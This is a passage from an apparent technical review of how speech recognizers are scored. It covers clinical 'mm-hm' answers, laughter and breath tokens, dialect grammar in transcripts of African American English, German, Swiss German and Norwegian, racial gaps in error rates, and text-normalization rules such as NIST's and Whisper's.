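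Some of these sounds have more than one use. The Rochester rules list "mm" as both agreement and stalling for time. "Mm-hm" is often a backchannel, a short response a listener gives while another person talks, and removing it from the middle of someone's story loses little. But if a doctor asks "Are you allergic to penicillin?", "mm-hm" is the whole answer. A cleaning or scoring rule that ignores every "mm-hm" because most are backchannels will also ignore the ones that are answers.

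Tran, Latif and colleagues (2023), in *"Mm-hm," "Uh-uh"*, measured how often recognizers for clinical conversation get these sounds wrong. In a sound studio, two native English speakers read aloud professional transcripts of 36 primary care visits that took place in Michigan between 2007 and 2009. In November 2021, the researchers ran the recordings through Google's and Amazon's recognizers for medical conversations.

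The transcripts contained 135,647 words, including 3,284 of what Tran and colleagues call non-lexical conversational sounds. About 2,000 of these were fillers or part of a disfluency, and 887 were acknowledgements or backchannels. Only about 155 expressed a yes or a no. The researchers judged that 76 of those, all but one of them spoken by patients, conveyed clinically relevant information, such as whether a patient had had other surgery.

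| What the researchers scored | Number | Google error rate | Amazon error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 132,363 | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Common conversational sounds | about 3,180 | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Sounds with clinical information | 76 | 94.7% | 98.7% |

The sounds in the last row have almost no effect on the overall WER. Getting all 76 wrong instead of right would raise a recognizer's WER by only 0.06 percentage points. In one example, the clinician asks whether the patient's father had lung cancer, and the "mm-hm" in reply is missing from the output. In another, "mm-hm" in reply to "Your vision is good?" becomes "is it". Tran and colleagues found no clinically relevant yes that had turned into a no, or the reverse. Nearly all the errors removed the answer or left something the researchers considered uninterpretable.

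Some of those errors may be only differences in spelling. Google's recognizer transcribed "mm-hm" 733 times as "um-hum", which is another common spelling of the same "yes". Counting those cases as correct would lower its error rate on the common sounds from 40.8% to about 18%. Its 94.7% error rate on the clinical sounds would probably fall a good deal too, since 57 of the 76 were "mm-hm". Tran and colleagues nonetheless counted the meaning as lost in all 72 of Google's clinical errors. Spelling doesn't explain most of Amazon's clinical errors, since its recognizer left out 64.5% of the clinical sounds altogether.

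Tran and colleagues argue that results would be worse in real clinics, with their noise and varied accents, than on the studio recordings. That is likely for most words. But a person reading "Mm-hm" from a page may not say it as a patient would, and a recognizer trained on real conversations might transcribe the natural version more accurately.

The recognizers in the study are now five years old, and no comparable test of newer ones seems to have appeared. A 2025 systematic review, *The impact of using AI-powered voice-to-text technology for clinical documentation*, repeats the 2023 figures. Tran and colleagues advised clinicians to confirm such answers aloud. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (2026), an interview study of programs that draft notes from recorded visits, one clinician describes doing something similar for gestures, by asking patients who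 point to a pain to say where "here" is.

### Laughter and breaths as tokens

Most recognizers leave laughter and breaths out of their transcripts. When Wagner and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper on recordings with tagged sounds, it scored zero for detecting them. One reason is a shortage of training examples. In *Beyond Words*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that few recordings have labels for such sounds, and that the labeled recordings contain far more breaths and laughter than cries and coughs.

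In *NVSpeech*, Liao, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained recognizers to output these sounds as tokens alongside the words, as in "You're so funny [Laughter]". Annotators first labelled 48,430 Mandarin utterances with 18 categories of sound. Some categories are physical, such as coughing and breathing. Others combine an interjection with its function, such as "en" as a confirmation, "ah" as a question and "oh" as surprise. The interjection labels record the annotator's interpretation of the speaker's tone, unlike a bare "mm" in an English transcript.

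Liao and colleagues used the character error rate, which works like WER but counts characters, because written Chinese has no spaces between words. On dialogue from games, their best recognizer had an error rate of 4.61% with the sound tokens and 2.11% without them. They then used a trained recognizer to label a much larger collection of 174,179 utterances, which developers of later systems have used as training data.

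Ordinary WER can penalize a recognizer for detecting a laugh. Suppose a speaker laughs and then says "you're coming", and the reference contains only the two words. A recognizer that outputs "[laugh] you're coming" has one insertion and a WER of 50%. If the scorer first deletes everything in brackets, the WER is 0% whether or not the recognizer detected the laugh.

Adding the laugh to the reference helps only partly, because WER can penalize a misplaced laugh more than a missing one. The reference "[laugh] you're coming" has three items, so a recognizer that omits the laugh has one deletion, for a WER of 33%. A recognizer that detects the laugh but puts it one word late, as in "you're [laugh] coming", has a deletion and an insertion, for a WER of 67%.

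Researchers therefore score sound tokens separately. Precision is the share of the recognizer's tokens that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference's tokens that it found. The usual summary is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Evaluators also have to decide how precisely a transcript must place each sound. *WESR* (2026), a benchmark of 927 Chinese and English utterances, scores position because it can change the meaning. Someone who laughs all the way through "I can't believe you did that!" sounds friendly, while laughter only on "that" may suggest mockery. The scorer first aligns the words, so that a misrecognized word does not shift the sounds. A sentence of N words then has 2N + 1 possible positions, one for each word and one for each gap, including the start and the end. A cough has to be in exactly the right gap. Laughing or whispering while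 speaking can span several words, and the recognizer gets partial credit for the words it marks correctly.

The best model in *WESR* had an F1 of 71.4% when all positions counted equally, but 38.0% when all 21 kinds of sound counted equally. Several models scored above 90% for singing, but none scored above 28% for words spoken with a laugh or 19% for breathing.

*The NVVSpeech Challenge 2026*, a competition in Mandarin and English, combined tokens and words in a single score. Xue, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The NVVSpeech Challenge 2026*, give the formula for its 16 kinds of sound:

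Score = 100 × [0.7 × F1 + 0.2 × (1 − D) + 0.1 × (1 − min(E, 1))]

As *Preserving Pretrained Expert Routing for Paralinguistic-Aware ASR* (2026) explains, a sound counts towards F1 only if its category is correct and its position is within two English words or five Chinese characters of the correct one. D measures how far the tokens are from their correct positions, on a scale from 0 to 1. E is the word or character error rate, with each token counted as one item. The winning system scored 66.32, compared with 33.32 for the organizers' baseline.

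This formula has the opposite bias to WER. A transcript with every word right and no sound tokens has an F1 of zero. If D is 1 when every token is missing, the transcript scores less than 10 out of 100. Word accuracy has so little weight that a developer can raise the score with a change that makes the words less accurate. In one system that Xue and colleagues review, further training raised the English F1 from 0.30 to 0.51 but also raised the WER without tokens from 25.6% to 35.0%. The higher F1 adds about 15 points to the score, and the extra word errors subtract about one.

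Other developers' recognizers lost less accuracy on words. The WER of the *WESR* model on an ordinary English test rose from 7.2% to 8.6% after training on sounds. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-Tail Rebalancing for Non-Verbal Vocalization-Aware ASR* that English WER rose from 6.3% to 7.1% when they trained their recognizer on rare sounds more often. On their own test recordings, the recognizer had an F1 of 0.90 for laughs, 0.30 for gasps and 0.09 for yawns. A second round of training, with every category equally common, raised the F1 for yawns to 0.39 but lowered it for breaths from 0.63 to 0.32. The exact figures are not very reliable because there were only 20 examples of each of these sounds.

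Breaths are difficult partly because annotators disagree about which ones to write down. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Xing-Audio-NVVASR*, found this out when they added 24,000 human-labelled utterances to their recognizer's training data and its score on 427 recordings from *WESR* fell. They listened to the recordings and found many audible breaths without a tag. Several annotators then relabelled the same audio under a simple rule, to tag every breath they could hear, however faint. The number of tagged breaths rose from 172 to 510, and the ranking of the two models reversed:

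| Reference labels | Score without the added data | Score with the added data |
|---|---|---|
| Original (172 breaths) | 72.69 | 65.10 |
| Relabelled (510 breaths) | 60.43 | 66.40 |

Xu and colleagues treat the missing tags as errors in the original reference. Some surely were errors, since they found that the original annotators had labelled quiet breaths inconsistently. But leaving out a faint breath can also be a choice of style, like leaving out an "um". The added training data was labelled under the same rule as the relabelled test, so the model trained on it had an advantage on that test, just as a verbatim recognizer does when scored against a verbatim reference. Even so, the model found only 22% of the breaths in podcast recordings labelled under that rule.

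## Dialect grammar and pronunciation in standard spelling

Dialect is harder to transcribe than an "um" or a breath, which a transcriber can leave out and still keep the speaker's sentence. Dialect words are part of the message, but they do not always match standard spelling or grammar. The transcriber can respell words to show how the speaker pronounced them, use standard spelling but keep the dialect's grammar, or replace the grammar with that of the standard language.

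Suppose a speaker of African American English (AAE) says that a man is about to ask why some people are usually late.

| Choice | Transcript |
|---|---|
| Respell the pronunciation, keep the grammar | he gonna aks why they be late |
| Use standard spelling, keep the grammar | he going to ask why they be late |
| Replace the grammar | he's going to ask why they're usually late |

If the middle version is the reference, each of the others has three errors in eight words, a WER of 38%. A scorer can remove the errors in the first version with a short list of equivalent spellings ("gonna" for "going to", "aks" for "ask"), but it can't safely do the same for the last version, because "they be late" and "they're late" mean different things.

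The "be" in this sentence is habitual, as in the earlier sentence about the store. "She be working" can be true while she is at home asleep, because it means only that she works regularly. "She working", without "be", normally means that she is at work now. A transcriber who changes "she be working" to "she's working" turns a statement about a habit into one about the present, and the reader cannot tell that it was changed.

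Speakers of African American English also follow rules when they leave out "is" or "are". *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) summarizes the linguist William Labov's account, in which speakers omit only these present-tense forms, never "was" or "were", and only where standard English allows a contraction. "He a pastor" is possible because standard English allows "he's a pastor". The verb stays in "I know who he is" because standard English doesn't allow "I know who he's".

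Transcribers can't always tell pronunciation from grammar. Many English speakers drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tes" and "guessed" like "guess". Someone who hears "she guess" may be hearing a past tense with an unpronounced ending or a verb without one. In doubtful cases, the transcribers of the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) use the standard spelling.

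### Whether to respell a pronunciation

Respelling preserves evidence of pronunciation that standard spelling hides. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) quotes a speaker from Princeville, North Carolina: "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name". A linguist counted five features of AAE in the recording. Two are grammatical: the "done" that marks the change as complete and the missing plural "s" on "name". The other three are in the pronunciation of "at", "that" and "Enterprise", which the transcript doesn't show. A researcher who wants to know which sounds cause recognition errors would have to go back to the audio.

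A few respellings, such as "gonna" and "tryna", are familiar enough that people type them in messages, and CORAAL's transcribers have a fixed list of such reduced forms. These forms rarely change the meaning, but they affect how formal the speaker seems. Heuser and colleagues point out that someone speaking in a job interview or a trial might prefer a transcript with the full forms.

Pronunciations without a familiar spelling are a bigger problem, because transcribers may not agree on what they heard. Mojarad and Tang had two annotators listen to 2,714 words such as "test" and judge whether the speaker had pronounced the whole final consonant cluster. They agreed on only 60.3% of the words, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.18, where 1 is perfect. If transcribers had to choose between "test" and "tes", their choices would be too inconsistent to score a recognizer against.

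Respelling can also be unfair. Speakers of many varieties of English reduce consonant clusters, though not equally often. A transcriber who types "tes" for a Black speaker and "test" for a white speaker with the same pronunciation makes only the Black speaker look careless.

Scoring against standard spelling penalizes some recognizers for spelling words as they were pronounced. In an informal look at their results, Mojarad and Tang noticed that wav2vec 2.0, a recognizer that converts sound to letters without a separate model of likely word sequences, often wrote "tes" for "test" and "dat" for "that". CORAAL uses the standard spellings, so these count as errors. Most readers would also call them errors, since they want the word "test". CORAAL keeps grammar as spoken, however, so a recognizer that adds an "is" the speaker didn't say is wrong.

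For most reference transcripts, CORAAL's combination of standard spelling and dialect grammar seems best. It loses the pronunciation, but it keeps the speaker's own words and gives transcribers fewer decisions to disagree about.

### Six transcripts of the same interviews

Not all professional transcribers follow this approach, as Heuser and colleagues found in transcripts of their ten hours of CORAAL interviews. Two of the four human transcripts came from Rev. The researchers ordered both as verbatim, but for one they also entered "Other African American" as the speakers' accent, hoping to get transcribers who knew the dialect. They added two machine transcripts, one from Rev's verbatim recognizer and one from OpenAI's Whisper large-v2.

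The researchers first scored the human transcripts against each other, using one as the reference and another as the hypothesis. The WERs ranged from about 10% to about 20%, even though they had ordered all three commercial transcripts as verbatim. The two Rev transcripts were the most alike. The CORAAL and Amberscript transcripts differed most, largely because one had many words that the other lacked. The recognizers' error rates varied by about 5 points depending on which human transcript was the reference, and both recognizers did worst against Amberscript's. A two- or three-point difference between recognizers therefore means little if they were scored against different people's transcripts.

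To find out where the differences came from, Heuser and colleagues wrote automatic tests for three categories:

- Verbatim choices, such as a missing filler, "um" in place of "uh", or a missing repetition or restart.
- Reduced forms and contractions, such as "gonna" for "going to" or "she'll" for "she will".
- Grammatical features that distinguish AAE from standard American English, for which they had 17 tests.

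Of the three categories, verbatim choices accounted for the most differences, followed by grammar, while reduced forms accounted for very few. Together they covered just under 30% of the differences, according to McNamara and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the original study. The rest presumably include mishearings, typing errors and choices of style that nobody wrote a test for. Grammar's share may also be too low, since a program that compares text can't detect some features. For example, AAE has a use of "stay" that depends on stress, but it is written the same way as any other "stay".

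Grammar made up an especially large share of the differences between Rev's recognizer and two of the human transcripts, CORAAL's and the Rev transcript without the accent tag. Heuser and colleagues suspect that Rev's transcribers and recognizer tend to standardize what they hear. That is plausible, but the percentages are weak evidence for it, because grammar's share also rises when two transcripts agree more about fillers. For example, 20 grammar differences are 10% of 200 differences but 20% of 100. The tests also don't show which of two transcripts altered the speaker's grammar. The researchers found part of the pattern confusing, since grammar made up about the same share of the differences among Rev's transcripts as of the differences between Rev's transcripts and CORAAL's.

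Rev's style guide is a better reason to suspect that transcribers standardized dialect grammar. In it, Rev told them to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", but gave no specific grammar rules and expected them to know or look up American English usage. For AAE, these two aims conflict. A transcriber who learned at school that "she be working" is ungrammatical may correct it, while one who knows the dialect may keep it. Some transcribers clean up a person's speech as a favour, as Bucholtz observed, but this can misrepresent what the person said. Court reporters' transcripts of AAE have the same problem.

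Heuser and colleagues, most of whom worked at Rev, suggest that the company clarify the instruction with examples and let customers choose whether a transcript keeps dialect grammar. This choice should be separate from the one between verbatim and non-verbatim, because a customer may well want "um" removed but dialectal "be" kept.

### Error rates for Black speakers

The best-known measurements of how accurately recognizers transcribe AAE come from a 2020 paper by Koenecke and colleagues, and are now mainly of historical interest. They tested commercial recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black speakers from CORAAL and 42 white speakers from California, using 2,141 short excerpts from each group, matched for length and for the speaker's age and gender. The average WER was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. Microsoft's recognizer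 had the lowest rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%. Averaged over the five recognizers, 23% of the Black speakers' excerpts had a WER above 50%, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

Differences in transcript style could have distorted this comparison, so the researchers standardized the text before scoring. In the human transcripts, they changed "aks" to "ask", because no recognizer would output "aks". In both human and machine transcripts, they changed "gonna" to "going to" and "tryna" to "trying to", and deleted fillers and swear words. In the example about the late people, these rules would remove all three errors from the respelled transcript but none from the one with standard grammar. The researchers therefore still counted it as an error when a recognizer "corrected" a speaker's grammar.

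Such corrections can explain only a small part of the gap. A linguist marked the AAE features in 150 of the excerpts. The average excerpt had 47 words, with 3.5 features of pronunciation and 0.5 of grammar. If each grammatical feature caused one error, the WER would rise by about 1 point, but the gap was 16 points. Koenecke and colleagues also found 206 phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. Although the reference words were identical, every recognizer made more errors for the Black speakers (13% against 7% for Microsoft's). The researchers concluded that the recognizers had trouble with pronunciation and prosody, probably because developers had trained them on too few recordings of Black speakers. Region may also have contributed, since the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the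 white speakers in California.

The same paper shows why a recognizer might add a missing verb. Many recognizers use a language model, which estimates how likely each word is to follow the previous ones. Perplexity measures how badly such a model predicts a phrase. For the text model GPT-2, it was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a similar bias in six larger text models, which favoured standard continuations even after a passage in AAE. These results come from text alone, so they don't show how often a recognizer, which also has the audio, makes the change.

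Three newer studies differ in what they can show about dialect. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared speakers from one region, the Pacific Northwest, but had only four people in each ethnic group, reading single words in a fixed sentence. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available recognizers on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Mojarad and Tang used 10,036 stretches of conversation from CORAAL but had no white speakers for comparison.

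| Study | Recognizer | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Average of five commercial systems | 35% | 19% |
| Scott and colleagues | Average of four commercial systems, tested in 2022 | 20% | 15% |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Mojarad and Tang | Whisper tiny.en | 28.5% | Not tested |
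| Mojarad and Tang | Kaldi GigaSpeech S | 56.4% | Not tested |

Reading aloud is easier to recognize than conversation, so the falling numbers in the first four rows don't show a trend. Black speakers had the highest WER of any ethnic group with all nine recognizers that Ginjala and colleagues tested, although Whisper-large-v3's gap between Black and white speakers could be due to chance. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest WER for Black speakers but one of the largest relative gaps, because its WER for white speakers was a third as high. Recognizers built around a large language model did not have wider racial gaps than the others. This is reassuring about pronunciation, but everyone read the same sentences, so the test can't show whether these recognizers correct dialect grammar.

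Mojarad and Tang's rates are high partly because, to compare designs, they chose small or older recognizers such as Whisper tiny.en, the smallest English version of Whisper. Their figures are a poor guide to the best recognizers now available, but newer ones will not necessarily perform more equally across speakers. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on regional and second-language accents, though not on AAE. The gap between standard and minority accents shrank reliably on only two of their eight sets of recordings.

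Mojarad and Tang's main result is that WER was 10 to 14 points higher when the speaker left out "is" or "are" than when the verb was there. Reduced consonant clusters, such as "tes" for "test", made individual words harder to recognize but raised the WER of the whole utterance by about 3 points at most. The researchers did not check what the recognizers wrote where the verb was missing. One added verb could account for much of the difference, since a single error in an eight-word utterance is a WER of 12.5%. If a recognizer wrote "they're" for "they" in "They almost alike", which a CORAAL speaker said, that would be one error in three words.

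Added verbs are probably only part of the explanation. The recognizers also made more errors on other words in the utterance, such as "almost", when the verb was missing. The missing verb raised WER by only 3 to 9 points in utterances that contained such clusters, possibly because those utterances were longer.

In 2020, Martin and Tang tested recognizers from Google and Mozilla on uses of "be" in CORAAL. The recognizers made more errors on habitual "be" and the words around it than on other uses of "be". For example, a recognizer can transcribe "be comin'" as "became", which turns a habit into a single past event. The experiment was small; *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022) reports that it used 30 instances.

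### Languages with a wider gap

AAE and standard American English share a spelling system, but Egyptian Arabic has no fixed spelling, so careful transcribers may write the same word differently. If a recognizer gets every word of a five-word sentence right but spells two of them differently from the reference transcript, its WER for that sentence is 40%.

In 2015, Ali and colleagues dealt with this by accepting a word if it matched any of several human transcripts, which lowered the measured error rates. They contrasted Arabic with English, where "enough" is correct and "enuf" is not. McNamara and colleagues, who describe the work, think even the English rule is too strict, because a child sending a text message might prefer "enuf".

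German dialects also lack a widely used spelling. For *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025), a transcriber improvised one based on how letters are pronounced in Standard German, and transcribed each dialect recording in both dialect and Standard German. This took five to eight minutes per minute of audio, compared with three to five for Standard German recordings. The researchers also sorted the words in Whisper's output into those identical to the Standard German reference, those that were different but valid, and those that were wrong; WER counts both of the last two groups as errors.

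Swiss German recognizers usually have to output Standard German, so they translate as well as transcribe. For example, Swiss German has no simple past tense, and a speaker's "I went" can become either "ich bin gegangen" or "ich ging". If the reference has the first and the recognizer outputs the second, the output has two errors against three reference words, a WER of 67%.

In *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, Akeret (2026) trained Whisper on 1,367 hours of Swiss German speech, mostly broadcasts with professional subtitles. The model's WER on a public test set was 25.6%. Excluding valid differences in tense, word order and Swiss spelling lowered it to 13.8%, though this figure depends on Akeret's judgement of what is valid.

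Akeret also trained a fresh copy of Whisper on the test set itself, with no other Swiss German data. Its WER on that test set was 13.88%, compared with the 17.5% published for an earlier system. In Akeret's view, the benchmark mainly measures how well a recognizer matches the conventions of the reference transcripts. But training on the test set could have lowered the WER by teaching the recognizer those conventions or by letting it memorize the transcripts, and the score alone doesn't show which.

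Norwegian has two official written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, and no official spoken one. People speak dialect even in parliament, and a recognizer has to produce whichever written standard the reader wants. Each standard allows many alternative forms. *The Norwegian Parliamentary Speech Corpus* (2022) gives the example of "vet" and "veit", both meaning "know". If the recognizer outputs one and the reference has the other, the scorer counts an error that readers would hardly mind. *Whispering in Norwegian* (Kummervold, de la Rosa et al., 2024) estimates that alternative spellings alone keep the lowest achievable WER on audiobooks at around 1% to 2%.

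Subtitles are a much larger source of mismatch. Kummervold and colleagues at the National Library of Norway adapted Whisper to Norwegian in two stages, and about three quarters of the audio in the first stage came from subtitled television. The subtitles condense speech so much that a word-for-word transcript would have a WER of around 30% against them. Such text suits television viewers but not linguists. The library has also released a verbatim version of its recognizer and a "semantic" version that tidies the wording.

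The National Library of Sweden likewise offers its Swedish versions of Whisper in a "strict" style, which stays close to the speech, and a condensed "subtitle" style. In *Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition*, Vesterbacka, Rekathati and colleagues (2025) report that their best model's WER was on average 47% lower than Whisper-large-v3's across three test sets. The test sets are mainly recordings of people reading aloud, who seldom hesitate or rephrase, so the scores are little help in choosing a style for an interview.

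## Scoring rules that change the transcript before comparison

Most evaluators rewrite both the reference and the hypothesis before comparing them, so a transcriber's decision to type "um" or "gonna" may not affect the score. Researchers call this step text normalization. The simplest procedures only remove formatting. The one in Google Cloud's *Measure and improve speech accuracy*, for example, removes punctuation and ignores capital letters. Other procedures delete words, respell them or leave certain errors out of the count, so the same output can have different error rates against the same transcript.

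### Omissions that cost nothing

NIST's *The 1997 Hub-5NE Evaluation Plan for Recognition of Conversational Speech* (1997) sets out rules for scoring telephone calls in Arabic, German, Mandarin and Spanish. NIST took 20 CallHome conversations in each language and scored five minutes of each. The plan advises developers to understand the rules when they design a recognizer, so that it will score well. Several kinds of speech get special treatment:

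- **Hesitations.** The scorer changes every hesitation sound in the reference to the same token, so "uh" for "um" is correct. Leaving the hesitation out costs nothing, but any other word in its place is a substitution.
- **Cut-off words.** Leaving one out costs nothing, and neither does a word that starts with the same letters, such as "absolutely" for "absolu-". Any other word is a substitution.
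- **Doubtful and foreign words.** If the transcriber marked a word as a guess or as foreign, the recognizer can output that word or nothing. A different word is a substitution.
- **Contractions.** The scorer compares full forms, such as "he is" for "he's".
- **Overlapping speech.** Nothing that the recognizer outputs while two people are talking at once counts as an error. This probably takes many backchannels out of the test, since listeners often say "mm-hm" while the other person is still talking.

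NIST justifies merging the hesitations by saying that they vary a lot in sound but are "functionally equivalent from a linguistic perspective". Clark and Fox Tree later disputed this, arguing that "um" signals a longer delay than "uh". The transcribers' unreliability is a better justification for the rule, because if people often mishear or miss "uh", a recognizer should not lose points for disagreeing with them about it.

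Words that a recognizer can omit without penalty still count towards the length of the reference, which lowers the error rate. Suppose 10 of the 100 words in a reference are hesitations. A recognizer that omits all 10 and makes 9 errors elsewhere has a WER of 9%. If the evaluator deleted the hesitations from the reference instead, the same 9 errors over 90 words would give a WER of 10%.

The rules also favour recognizers that never output a hesitation. They don't count a missing "um" as an error, but they count an "um" that the transcriber didn't type as an insertion. Developers can therefore get the lowest score by deleting every hesitation from the output, including the correct ones.

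Contractions can produce errors even when the recognizer gets every word right. People check the expansions in the reference, so "he's gone" becomes "he has gone", but the scorer expands contractions in the recognizer's output using default rules. If the default for "he's" is "he is", the scorer counts a substitution error. NIST did not require recognizers to expand contractions themselves but noted that doing so might be preferable.

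NIST used only one reference per recording, although it expected some ambiguous cases and mistakes. Recognizers still made so many errors on this kind of speech that it was "not considered cost effective" to pay for several independent transcripts. That was reasonable in 1997, when a few disputed words made little difference to a high error rate. It is a weak reason now, because the Linguistic Data Consortium's careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of the words in English telephone conversations, and good recognizers have total error rates in the same range.

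### The Switchboard test, rescored

In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) measured how much such rules matter by rescoring the output of six recognizers on NIST's Switchboard test from 2000 with one change after another. The recognizers date from early 2022 or before, so their error rates are a poor guide to current products, but the effects of the rules are still informative. The table shows the WER (%) of five of them, with each row adding a change to those above it. Kaldi is a free toolkit that researchers often use as a baseline.

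| Scoring | Kaldi | Google | Amazon | Microsoft | IBM Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original references and list of equivalent words | 10.18 | 11.10 | 8.25 | 8.62 | 4.63 |
| List from a later evaluation, RT-03 | 9.94 | 10.88 | 8.07 | 7.96 | 4.40 |
| List from its successor, RT-04F | 9.92 | 10.86 | 8.05 | 7.95 | 4.39 |
| Corrected references | 8.15 | 8.65 | 5.65 | 6.08 | 2.72 |
| Contracted or full forms accepted | 8.07 | 8.41 | 5.51 | 5.79 | 2.63 |
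| Hesitations deleted from the output | 7.86 | 8.41 | 5.28 | 5.30 | 2.45 |
| Missing backchannels free | 7.77 | 7.55 | 5.17 | 4.54 | 2.43 |
| Backchannels deleted from the output | 6.48 | 7.55 | 5.08 | 4.54 | 2.37 |
| Reference joined into one long segment | 6.43 | 6.42 | 5.01 | 4.50 | 2.30 |

Correcting the references made the biggest difference for all five, accounting for about half of Google's total improvement and about 70% of IBM's. A professional linguist listened to the audio again and could also consult four commercial human transcripts. Most of the changes involved contractions. The official script for preparing the references had expanded every contraction, and the scorer then expanded those in the recognizer's output too. "I'm" therefore counted as two deletions if the recognizer missed it and as two correct words if it got it right. The linguist restored whichever form the speaker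 had used. Faria and colleagues don't report how much of the improvement came from contractions and how much from words that the original transcribers had misheard.

In the next row, either a contraction or its expansion can match, so "I'm" counts as one word or two depending on what the recognizer output. The researchers then deleted hesitations from the output, as the NIST rules encourage. Google's WER stayed at 8.41% because its recognizer never output hesitations.

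Google's recognizer never output backchannels such as "uh-huh", and NIST's rules counted each missing one as a deletion. When Faria and colleagues stopped counting these omissions as errors, Google's WER fell from 8.41% to 7.55%, although its output was the same. The change removed a penalty for a design choice, but it disadvantaged recognizers that did output backchannels, since they could still get one wrong. The researchers therefore deleted backchannels from every recognizer's output, and Kaldi's WER fell from 7.77% to 6.48%. This treats all the recognizers equally, but the test no longer measures whether they can transcribe backchannels.

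The last change joins the reference into one long segment. NIST's software compares texts one utterance at a time, so a word whose time stamp is slightly off can otherwise end up in the wrong utterance. This change lowered Google's WER by another 1.1 points.

The scoring rules also affect how the recognizers rank. Amazon's recognizer had a lower WER than Microsoft's under the original scoring but a higher one in the last row. Kaldi's WER was 0.9 points lower than Google's under the original scoring, 0.2 points higher once missing backchannels no longer counted as errors, 1.1 points lower in the next row, and the same in the last. IBM's figures are not fully comparable with the others, because its research system received audio that people had already cut into utterances. When Google's recognizer received audio cut the same way, its WER was 5.09%.

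Researchers had earlier claimed to match human transcribers on Switchboard, with human word error rates (WER) of 5.1% to 5.9%. IBM's record was 4.3%. Rescoring lowered the WER of IBM's system by 2.3 points, so claims of parity depend heavily on how evaluators scored both the systems and the human transcribers.

Faria and colleagues suggest that precision, the share of the words in a transcript that are correct, is a fairer way to compare people with machines. It ignores deletions, so it does not penalize a transcriber for leaving out a stammer. The firm TranscribeMe supplied both a "verbatim" transcript, with a WER of 4.33%, and a cheaper "first draft", with a WER of 12.95%. Their precision was almost the same, at 97.5% and 97.3%, so the draft's main fault was missing words. Part of the difference in WER may come from the scoring, because the draft did not label the speakers and the researchers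 had to merge the two sides of each conversation. However, a recognizer can raise its precision by leaving out every word it is likely to get wrong.

### The Whisper normalizer

Many evaluators now use the text normalizer that OpenAI released with its Whisper recognizer. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) explains that OpenAI tested Whisper on collections of recordings without training it on their transcripts, so it could not learn each collection's format. The normalizer was meant to keep harmless format differences from counting as errors. On several test sets it cut WER by up to half, usually because of a quirk such as reference transcripts that put a space before the apostrophe in contractions.

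For English, the normalizer makes these main changes to both texts:

- It deletes anything in square or round brackets.
- It deletes six words: "hmm", "mm", "mhm", "mmm", "uh" and "um".
- It writes contractions and informal short forms in full.
- It converts number words to digits, so "ten thousand dollars" becomes "$10000".
- It converts British spellings to American ones.
- It removes accents, most punctuation and other symbols.

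It does not remove repetitions, false starts, self-corrections, or phrases such as "you know". A cut-off word loses its hyphen but stays in the text. If the reference is "sh- she is coming" and the recognizer outputs "she is coming", the scorer counts "sh" as a deletion, giving a WER of 25%. Under NIST's rules the WER would be 0%. Because such rules leave many style differences in place, McNamara and colleagues argue for scoring against several references.

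The two sets of rules produce different transcripts of the sentence about the store. The clean version omits the "um" and three repeated words that the verbatim version keeps.

| Comparison | No normalization | NIST 1997 | Whisper normalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean output, verbatim reference | 33% (4/12) | 25% (3/12) | 27% (3/11) |
| Verbatim output, clean reference | 50% (4/8) | 50% (4/8) | 38% (3/8) |

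The Whisper normalizer deletes "um" from the reference, which leaves three deletions over eleven words. NIST's rules also don't count the missing "um" as an error, but they keep it in the word count. In the second row, the "um" is in the output but not in the reference, so NIST's rules count it as an error. The Whisper normalizer deletes this "um" too, which makes it fairer to verbatim recognizers than NIST's rules are, but the repeated words still give the verbatim output a word error rate of 38%.

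The normalizer removes only some differences in dialect spelling. It expands "gonna" but leaves "aks" unchanged, so the respelled sentence about people who are usually late still has one error in eight words when scored against the standard spelling, a WER of 12.5%.

The normalizer can mishandle the notation in a detailed transcript. In a CallHome reference, it strips the brackets from "{laugh}" and leaves the word "laugh", which a recognizer must then output to avoid an error. It also deletes any guess that a transcriber has put in double round brackets. If the guess was right, the word counts as an insertion error when a recognizer outputs it. Evaluators can prevent both problems by preparing the reference before normalizing it.

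OpenAI's researchers developed the rules by looking through Whisper's errors, so they acknowledged that the normalizer might favour Whisper. They compared it with the rules that Koenecke and colleagues had written for their study of racial disparities. The two had similar effects on most test sets, but on CallHome, Switchboard and a set of newspaper sentences read aloud, OpenAI's rules lowered Whisper's WER more than they lowered other recognizers'. The differences came from contractions and numbers, such as "$68 million" for "sixty-eight million dollars". Most readers would accept either form, so the lower scores seem fair to Whisper. But they also show that a normalizer helps most where its developers have looked for problems, and nobody had looked through the other recognizers' errors in the same way.

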